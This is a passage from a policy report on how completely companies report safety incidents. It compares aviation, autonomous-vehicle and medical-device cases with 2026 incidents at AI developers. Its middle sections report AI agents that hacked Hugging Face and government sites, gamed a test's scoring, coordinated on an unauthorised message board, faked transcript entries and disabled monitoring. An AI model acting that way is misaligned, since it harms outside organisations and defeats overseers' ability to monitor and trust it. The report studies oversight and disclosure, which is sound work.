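Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that alerts the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Ground stations can pick up these alerts, which gives officials a record that does not depend on pilots' reports. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9* describes a European programme that gathered about 10,000 reports from more than 200 airlines in 2008–2011, and separately collected collision-avoidance alerts from 13 radar stations. Matching the two by time and place would identify alerts that crews had not reported.

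Flight recorders capture even more, and almost all new airliners have them. They also correct errors of memory. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far turbulence made their aircraft drop. But the National Academies point out that many small private aircraft lack recorders, and that combining recordings from every airline would be expensive and raise privacy problems. They suggest analysing a random sample instead.

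Automatic records can't help prevent accidents if nobody examines them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then reviewed flights between October 2021 and December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, according to FlightGlobal. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). At least once a month, a helicopter had triggered a collision-avoidance instruction in an airliner.

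The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in safety reporting. The army's safety staff therefore did not recognise that helicopters routinely flew too high. The FAA had relevant data but did not review them regularly, and the NTSB included this failure in the probable cause of the accident.

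### Why immunity for a pilot is different from immunity for a company

A pilot who reports a mistake is spared a personal penalty, but the airline remains responsible for its training, schedules and maintenance. The FAA can learn from the report and still act against the airline on other evidence. If the FAA also excused the airline, the organisation best able to prevent the next mistake would have less reason to do so. As described earlier, sweeping immunity for US companies that audited their own environmental violations was associated with more pollution.

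The conditions of the ASRS waiver also suit individuals better than companies. Many pilots can go five years without a violation, but an airline with hundreds of flights a day would find that much harder. It is easier to judge whether an error was inadvertent when it was one pilot's than when it was a company's, because if crews keep making errors from fatigue, managers may have deliberately approved the schedule that tired them.

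The FAA has a separate voluntary disclosure programme for companies, with stricter terms than ASRS, which does not require pilots to fix anything they report. To avoid a fine, an airline generally has to stop an inadvertent violation immediately, develop a lasting fix and disclose the violation before the FAA learns of it from another source.

It would be difficult to give AI developers the anonymity that pilots get. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers. Removing OpenAI's name from a report on the Hugging Face breach would not have disguised the company for long.

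An ASRS-style waiver would also give AI engineers little protection. Pilots worry about the regulator because it can suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, and SB 53 penalises the developer for unreported incidents. An engineer who wants to report an incident has more to fear from their employer, so the EU's ban on retaliation against aviation staff is a closer model.

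## What outside checks found about AI companies' own accounts in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the runway searches at Kennedy Airport. But in 2026 several outsiders gathered evidence about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that did not depend entirely on what the companies chose to publish. They included the victim of an attack, independent researchers and California's Attorney General. Their findings show that some of the companies' accounts were late and incomplete, but not exactly how late or how incomplete.

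### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut the agents off on 13 July. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It had already told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

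OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own investigation began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged agents that were attacking OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They told Hugging Face, which replied that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore learned of its involvement a week after the attack ended, and announced it publicly the next day, 21 July.

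OpenAI also told the European Commission before its announcement, as described earlier, while California concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack, which it described publicly in August.

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
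| 27 June | An alert led responders to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, told its vendor the next day and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

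These dates show how much a reporting deadline depends on how the law defines "discovery". A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if it had started when responders traced the agents' activity on 27 June, but on 4 August if it had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A company could defend the later date, because nobody can report a breach that has not happened yet. But the activity traced in June was itself a containment failure, and officials who had heard about it could have asked why the test was still running.

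OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also discloses in its technical report that agents in other training runs had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on 13 May and 26 May, about two months before the breach. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) called its 21 July statement preliminary, and later disclosures considerably changed the account of the incident. In the statement, OpenAI described agents that were "hyperfocused" on solving their test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions, but it did not mention the warnings in May and June. OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack.

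On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. The public first heard about the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. The full chronology followed on 26 August.

Independent researchers then corrected the account of the agents' motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still described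 looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack, but acknowledged that in many cases the agents had continued it days after getting the right answer.

The difference could matter legally, because an agent's attempt to trick its evaluators is closer to the deception that SB 53 covers than cheating by looking up answers is. An official who had only the July statement would have had less reason to ask about deception.

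Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's August report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published on 29 July, was a few pages shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose. OpenAI identified one affected service only as "Organization 1". The company was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation.

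### What METR could check

METR's investigation is the most detailed outside check of an AI company's records so far, but it could not have found unreported incidents. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day. The terms of the investigation did not allow METR to confirm this.

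METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise extended, how well the company had investigated it, or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents. The last question would have been the most useful for judging whether OpenAI's disclosures were complete. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but thought it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", Mission Local reported.

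METR tested whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss anything the company has not yet recognised. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited the researchers back and provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

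This small version of the tracing test described earlier showed that METR had nearly complete records of one known incident. To find unknown incidents, a regulator would have to run the same test on far more records, starting from evidence such as network logs instead of a message board that everyone already knew about.

The records were not fully reliable. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small experiment. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR said it was concerned that these agents made errors and had poor judgment, and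 the researchers did not catch some of the errors for some time.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions from the report, except where noted. The researchers also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

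METR wants a fuller investigation in which outsiders can run every model involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That search could show how often comparable incidents had occurred, which the terms of the August investigation did not cover.

### Traces that outsiders found

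In early September, outsiders revealed two more cases, the takeover of the German wiki and the activity on RubyGems described earlier. Both had begun before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own.

On 28 July, almost four weeks after activity on the wiki had ended, OpenAI wrote in an update that it had not identified any other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach. This may well have been accurate, since thousands of edits to a dormant site did far less harm than breaking into a company. But readers could not tell from the update whether OpenAI had found the wiki edits and considered them minor, or had not found them.

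Later that month, researchers from the nonprofit Transluce and other organisations found signs of even earlier activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) on 23 September and released about 30,000 scans that agents appear to have requested. The activity goes back at least to 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, two months before the earliest event in OpenAI's technical report. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025. The most recent activity was on 16 September, three weeks after OpenAI had described its new safeguards.

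The agents also tried three times to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. The agents seem to have been doing ordinary research tasks, and turned to hacking when they could not get the data in other ways. The researchers found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but they could see only public scans.

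Nobody can be certain from these records who was running the agents. Cable and colleagues link the Australian and Data USA attempts to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing match, but they do not make the same link for New Mexico. One of the techniques in the records also appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, which fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. This is good evidence that much of the traffic had a common source. It is weaker evidence about the requests in March and November, which came before the wiki activity and so have no matching dates to compare.

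An outsider can often show that an agent visited a website, but only a developer's logs can confirm whose agent it was. Similar behaviour does not prove that two agents belong to the same company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three October posts by volunteers. In one, models from three other developers tried to get around website restrictions while taking public tests. In the other two, the model and its operator are unknown.

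A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), covers a US Department of Education site that received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. Over 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, although an agent can use any label. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. A spokesperson replied that the incident had not affected the department's services.

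The researchers also found 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, 13 of which contained attacks, but did not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. None of the agents in the second report appears to have obtained non-public information, so many of these cases would fall outside a law that counts only harm. They still show how agents behave when a task is difficult.

### The notice to Australia

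On 10 September, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare and welfare payments, about an event that had occurred in June, at least 72 days earlier. The public learned of it 13 days after the notice, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI then acknowledged its involvement.

Cable and colleagues published their first report the same day and thought the events probably overlapped with the ones they had found. But their evidence showed only failed attempts, on a different agency's site, while Albanese spoke of infiltration. Either the government and OpenAI had evidence missing from the public records, or the two accounts describe partly different events.

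The Australian case shows an advantage and a limit of having the developer notify the agency. OpenAI alerted the agency before the researchers published, so it may have found the event in its own records. But an agency that learns in September of a possible intrusion in June may already have deleted some of the records it needs to investigate.

### Companies' searches of their own records

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to search its evaluation records for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified its evaluation contractor and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, then published an account on 30 July.

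Anthropic disclosed the incidents six days after finding them, but the earliest dated from April. The company concedes that it or its contractor could have noticed sooner by monitoring the evaluations as they ran or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. In one incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of data from a real company's database. In another, a model published malicious software to a software registry, and it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's own defences removed it. The registry's operators apparently did not know that an Anthropic evaluation was responsible until the company told them.

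To protect those affected, Anthropic did not name the organisations and at first promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript. Outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on Anthropic's descriptions. Anthropic later revised its view of how much the models were to blame.

The first review found three of the four known incidents, so it caught at most 75% of the incidents of this kind. The share could be lower if Anthropic's later, wider search also missed some. Anthropic had published the number of runs it searched, so readers at least knew how much material its count covered.

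The contractor behind all four evaluations may matter beyond Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the site reported over the summer on breaches at three AI companies involving one vendor. One contractor's records could therefore help a regulator check several developers' reports.

OpenAI has released the results of its own review in stages since July. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press, citing California's lawsuit, reports that the company disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

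Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the disabled monitoring on their own. But when a review lasts for months, every interim count is provisional. OpenAI's July update mentioned "a small number of cases" without stating how many records the company had searched, so readers could not tell whether there were few incidents or the search was still at an early stage.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

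Officials asked OpenAI for evidence long before California sued. On 4 August, several state attorneys general asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant records (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Members of Congress also demanded key documents, "to little avail" according to Mission Local. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then served a subpoena at the end of September.

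California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint cites the company's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Even so, the state says it has received little evidence. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office warns that the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg" because OpenAI has not answered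 its detailed questions. If that account is right, the state had a total about seven weeks after the subpoena, but not the details needed to check it.

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It makes two main legal claims:

- OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.
- It violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safe its models were and how closely it controlled its tests.

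The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. According to KPBS, the state wants damages in addition to the court order, penalties and surrender of profits described earlier.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation, the notices to affected organisations and the stronger safeguards as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". OpenAI also says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. In the replies quoted in the press, OpenAI does not dispute the figure of 80, but no court has tested the allegations.

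### Why 80 incidents do not give an underreporting rate

By the end of September, OpenAI had confirmed, or researchers had linked it to, incidents involving about eight targets or groups of targets: Hugging Face, the German wiki, RubyGems, Data USA, the Australian government sites, and the websites of the US Education Department, Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau. This 8 and the figure of 80 do not measure the same thing, so dividing them to get 10% does not reliably show what share of OpenAI's incidents the public knew about.

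The 80 incidents are losses of control, and many of them may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI. The state's wording makes this less clear, because the complaint refers to losses of control during testing, while Bonta's office also describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". If, for example, 60 of the 80 stayed inside OpenAI's network and all eight public cases were among the other 20, the public would have known about 40% of the incidents that reached outsiders.

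It is also unclear what counts as one loss of control. The state cannot be counting individual agents, because about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. But OpenAI could have counted test runs, targets or separate breakdowns in its controls. Anthropic's first review, for example, found three incidents if counted by affected organisation, or six if counted by test run.

The eight public cases may not all be among the 80. The figure of 80 covers testing, but some of the agents that visited public websites may have been in training. The two counts may also cover different periods. The press accounts do not say what period OpenAI's figure covers or when OpenAI reported it to the state, and the count of eight ended before OpenAI disclosed further incidents in October.

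Finally, telling the public is different from reporting to an authority, and the underreporting rate covers only reportable incidents. California decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold. If none of the 80 met the definition, OpenAI's underreporting rate under SB 53 would be zero, even if the public had heard about few of them. Still, if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI knew of many more failures of control than it had disclosed.

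A list of the 80 cases with dates and targets would be much more useful than the total. An investigator could check how many of the outsiders' eight cases were on it. If six were, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 80 × 8 / 6, or about 107 cases, which would suggest that OpenAI was unaware of roughly 27. That estimate would apply mainly to incidents that left traces outside the company, because outsiders cannot find the others.

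### How long disclosure took

The table compares some of the delays, using public accounts of 2026 incidents. It shows the number of days from the end of each event, or a range where only the month is public.

| Event | Who noticed first | Days until those affected were notified | Days until the public knew of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | The victim | 7 (it already knew of the attack) | 8 |
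| Anthropic's earliest incident, April | Anthropic | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Event at Services Australia, June | Possibly OpenAI | 72–101 | 85–114 |
| Attempt on US Education Department, 17 June | Outside researchers | 100 | About 100 |

In the first two cases, the companies published within a week of when they say they discovered the incident. Most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before that discovery, when nobody was checking for incidents. A shorter legal deadline would not have reduced that delay, but a duty to monitor might have. OpenAI's case is less clear because some of its staff had seen warning signs since May.

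Manifold Security, a security vendor, has compiled a larger ledger of 59 incidents. The median time to disclosure was 70 days, and outsiders were the first to notice 18 of them (31%). The company has a commercial interest in making AI incidents look common and poorly handled, so other researchers should check its entries before anyone relies on them.

Even an accurate ledger would probably make disclosure look faster than it is, because it omits incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. The median of 59 delays is the 30th shortest. If another 30 incidents from the same period are still secret and each eventually takes longer to disclose than any in the ledger, the true median will be the 45th shortest of 89, which may be well above 70 days. The share of incidents that outsiders noticed is also hard to interpret, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a developer's network, and those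 incidents enter the ledger only if the company reveals them.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, about two weeks after the reports on the German wiki, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This threshold is lower than SB 53's and would suit near misses, whose importance is often unclear at first.

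OpenAI disclosed more after publishing the framework, including the websites of two federal agencies and the agents that disabled monitoring. Its log review and the state's investigation were also under way, so the framework may not have been the reason. California used some of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures as evidence in its lawsuit, so publishing an incident can carry the same legal risk as answering a subpoena.

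The framework is OpenAI's own promise, and no regulator checks whether the company keeps it. According to the state, two months after making the promise, OpenAI had still disclosed fewer losses of control to the public than to Bonta's office. Some of the missing cases may have been too minor to publish or still under review. Without the list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework allowed OpenAI to leave them out.

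## Cases in which companies were punished for false or missing reports

California's suit against OpenAI is still pending, so the decided cases about missing incident reports come from other industries. The closest comparison is self-driving cars, where software makes the decisions and the company holds most of the records.

### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, ordered named companies to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and control their speed while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because the driver took over right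 before impact.

The order also specifies when a company has discovered an incident, which SB 53 leaves open. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a company has notice of a crash once it receives information about the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news report, even if it has not verified the facts. A company does not have to report crashes it never hears about, so manufacturers whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than those that rely on customers to tell them.

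NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies must now report the most serious crashes within five days and less serious ones monthly, and they no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to disclose. This saves paperwork but makes concealment easier, because a company hiding a crash no longer has to put a false statement in writing every month.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve it for three more years. NHTSA also said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. It expects about 9,600 submissions a year from 110 companies. The agency checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to find missing reports. Some commenters wanted the reports to be independently verified, but NHTSA replied that this would delay important information and add to companies' work.

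### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise told three authorities about the crash the next day, but did not tell any of them about the dragging.

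| Authority | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Showed a video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Said by telephone that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October |

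The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise staff tried to show NHTSA the whole video in a videoconference, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. They sent a copy that day, so NHTSA had the evidence almost from the start. The written report was still incomplete, because the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" and Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise omitted it again in its ten-day report and first described it in a report on 3 November.

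The California DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023). A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. The DMV discovered the omission because the two authorities discussed the same crash and one had seen more of the video. Cal OES and the EU's AI Office could similarly compare what a developer has told each of them about an incident.

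Cruise later claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three authorities, including the full video. The utilities commission's analyst disputed this under oath. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) states that Cruise gave the commission the video only after a formal data request, more than two weeks after the crash.

### How the authorities punished Cruise

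The DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

The utilities commission began its own case in December. Its rules forbid misleading the commission, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that leaving out essential facts can break them even without intent to mislead. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account, and Cruise eventually paid the $112,500, according to Carrier Management (2024).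 The commission's ruling had also cited a provision allowing up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted separately. Under that provision, the maximum for 15 days would have been $1.5 million.

Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which the agency signed in September 2024. The penalty was based on the Safety Act, which treats each day of a reporting failure as a separate violation. The order does not explain how NHTSA calculated the amount. The two incomplete reports went uncorrected for 31 and 23 days, and 54 days at the 2025 maximum of $27,874 a day would come to about $1.5 million. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the penalty was more than a token one under the law as written.

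In November 2024, the Justice Department charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. They gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available, although it had offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation.

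This charge depended on a federal agency having received the false record. SB 53 reports go to a state office, so federal prosecutors might not be able to bring the same charge over a false report unless a federal agency was also involved.

Cruise afterwards reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting, hold regular meetings and report every 90 days on matters such as software updates and traffic violations. The order's base term was two years, ending in September 2026 unless NHTSA extended it. Cruise also dismissed nine executives, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

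The California Public Utilities Commission also changed the state's rules for the whole industry in November 2024 with its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024).

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla in August 2025 after noticing that many of the company's reports described crashes from several months earlier. At the time of those crashes, the order generally gave companies one or five days to report a crash. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

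The inquiry also covers crashes that Tesla may never have reported. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 100 possibly late reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It asked for a history of system outages that could have affected reporting, and for any data sources from which reports might still be incomplete. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had learned about from a newspaper article.

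The AI Office could adapt these questions for AI developers. Officials could use a company's history of outages to decide which periods to search. Asking the company to name its incomplete data sources would also make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know data was missing.

Each violation can cost a company up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla would reach the maximum if it filed 100 reports 50 days late each. The maximum is about 0.14% of the company's 2024 revenue of roughly $98 billion.

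NHTSA required answers by 21 November 2025. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency whether it had examined another possible gap in Tesla's data. They warned that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits crash data, so Tesla's automatic system may miss some of the worst crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also objected that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA's inquiry is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and a data fault would differ from the Cruise case, in which the company omitted something its staff knew.

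### Two medical-device makers

EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a system called Ancure for repairing a weakened main artery without open surgery. The part that delivered the implant could get stuck inside the patient. The company sold 7,632 devices between September 1999 and March 2001 and reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA. It failed to report another 2,628, including cases in which 12 patients died and 57 needed emergency surgery. In June 2003, the company pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million in criminal and civil penalties.

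The company reported 172 of 2,800 known malfunctions, or 6%, which is an unusually direct measure of how complete its reporting was. Hospital staff were present for every malfunction, but the FDA learned the scale of the problem from an anonymous letter from seven employees in October 2000.

Nine of the ten felonies were for shipping "misbranded" devices, and the tenth was for making false statements to the FDA. Under US law, a device is misbranded if its manufacturer has not filed the required reports on it, so selling it becomes an offence. SB 53 has no similar rule, so a developer that fails to report an incident can go on selling access to the model.

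EndoVascular stopped selling Ancure in March 2001, then brought it back that August with the FDA's approval. Guidant, its parent company, abandoned the product in 2003. Reporting problems at Guidant continued after the prosecution. In 2010, Guidant pleaded guilty to withholding information from the FDA about heart defibrillators that could short-circuit, and it later paid $296 million. Some of that conduct took place after the 2003 plea.

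Olympus Medical Systems, a Japanese manufacturer, pleaded guilty in December 2018 to three counts of distributing misbranded devices. It had not filed required reports about infections in 2012 and 2013 linked to its duodenoscopes, flexible instruments that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine. Bacteria could survive in the tip after cleaning and infect the next patient. Olympus paid an $80 million fine, forfeited another $5 million, and agreed to reform its compliance procedures.

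Outbreaks at American hospitals had drawn attention to the instruments. After inspecting Olympus in 2015, the FDA accused it of waiting about three years to report a cluster of 16 infections. Hisao Yabe, a former senior executive responsible for regulatory matters, also pleaded guilty to one count. His conviction shows that prosecutors can hold individuals as well as companies responsible for missing reports.

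### The conviction of Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when hackers contacted the company in November 2016. They had stolen data about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days before, Sullivan had testified under oath to the FTC, which was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber.

Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new chief executive made the breach public in November 2017, after an internal investigation.

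In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, although prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. It rejected his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, which would have meant there was no felony to conceal.

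Both charges against Sullivan required more than failing to report an incident, so his case does not make every such failure a federal crime. The FTC had an investigation under way, and he took active steps to hide the breach. But the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so an executive who deliberately hid a relevant incident from that investigation could face a similar charge.

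Prosecutors did not charge Uber itself, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach. Uber had already paid $148 million in 2018 to settle the states' claims over the delay.

### How large the penalties were

The table compares each penalty with the annual revenue of the company or its parent.

| Case | Total penalty | Annual revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | $2.1 million | General Motors, 2023: $172 billion | 0.001% |
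| EndoVascular | $92.4 million | Guidant, 2002: $3.2 billion | 2.9% |
| Olympus | $85 million | Parent group, year to March 2018: about $7 billion | 1.2% |
| Uber | $148 million | Uber, 2018: $11.3 billion | 1.3% |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year. That is a larger share of revenue than General Motors' subsidiary paid, but about a hundredth of the share Olympus and Uber paid. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue is close to the share EndoVascular paid, which came to about $12,100 for every device the company had sold.

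Fines were a small part of Cruise's losses from the crash. The DMV had far more leverage than the other authorities because suspending Cruise's permits stopped its driverless business in San Francisco. AI developers do not need a licence to train or sell a model in California, so the state has no permit to suspend. But the DMV's first reason for the suspension was that the cars were unsafe, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had reported the dragging immediately.

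### How the omissions came to light

| Case | What exposed the omission | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A video, and a conversation between two agencies | About a week from the DMV |
| EndoVascular | A letter from insiders | About a year |
| Olympus | Infected patients, then an inspection | About three years |
| Uber | New managers' internal investigation | A year |
| Tesla (undecided) | Crash dates in its own late reports | Several months or more |

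These cases show that authorities can discover omissions in several ways. They cannot be used to estimate the detection probability in the deterrence model, because incidents that companies successfully hide never become cases.

The cases are also a biased sample of the incidents that become known. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, so they are more likely to pursue a company whose emails show that staff knew the truth than one whose staff misread an ambiguous rule. In all four decided cases, people outside the company also knew that something had happened: a pedestrian, surgeons, infected patients or the hackers. Incidents inside an AI developer's network may have no outside witness. Insiders and inspections would be the routes in the table most likely to expose them.

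### Whether enforcement increases reporting

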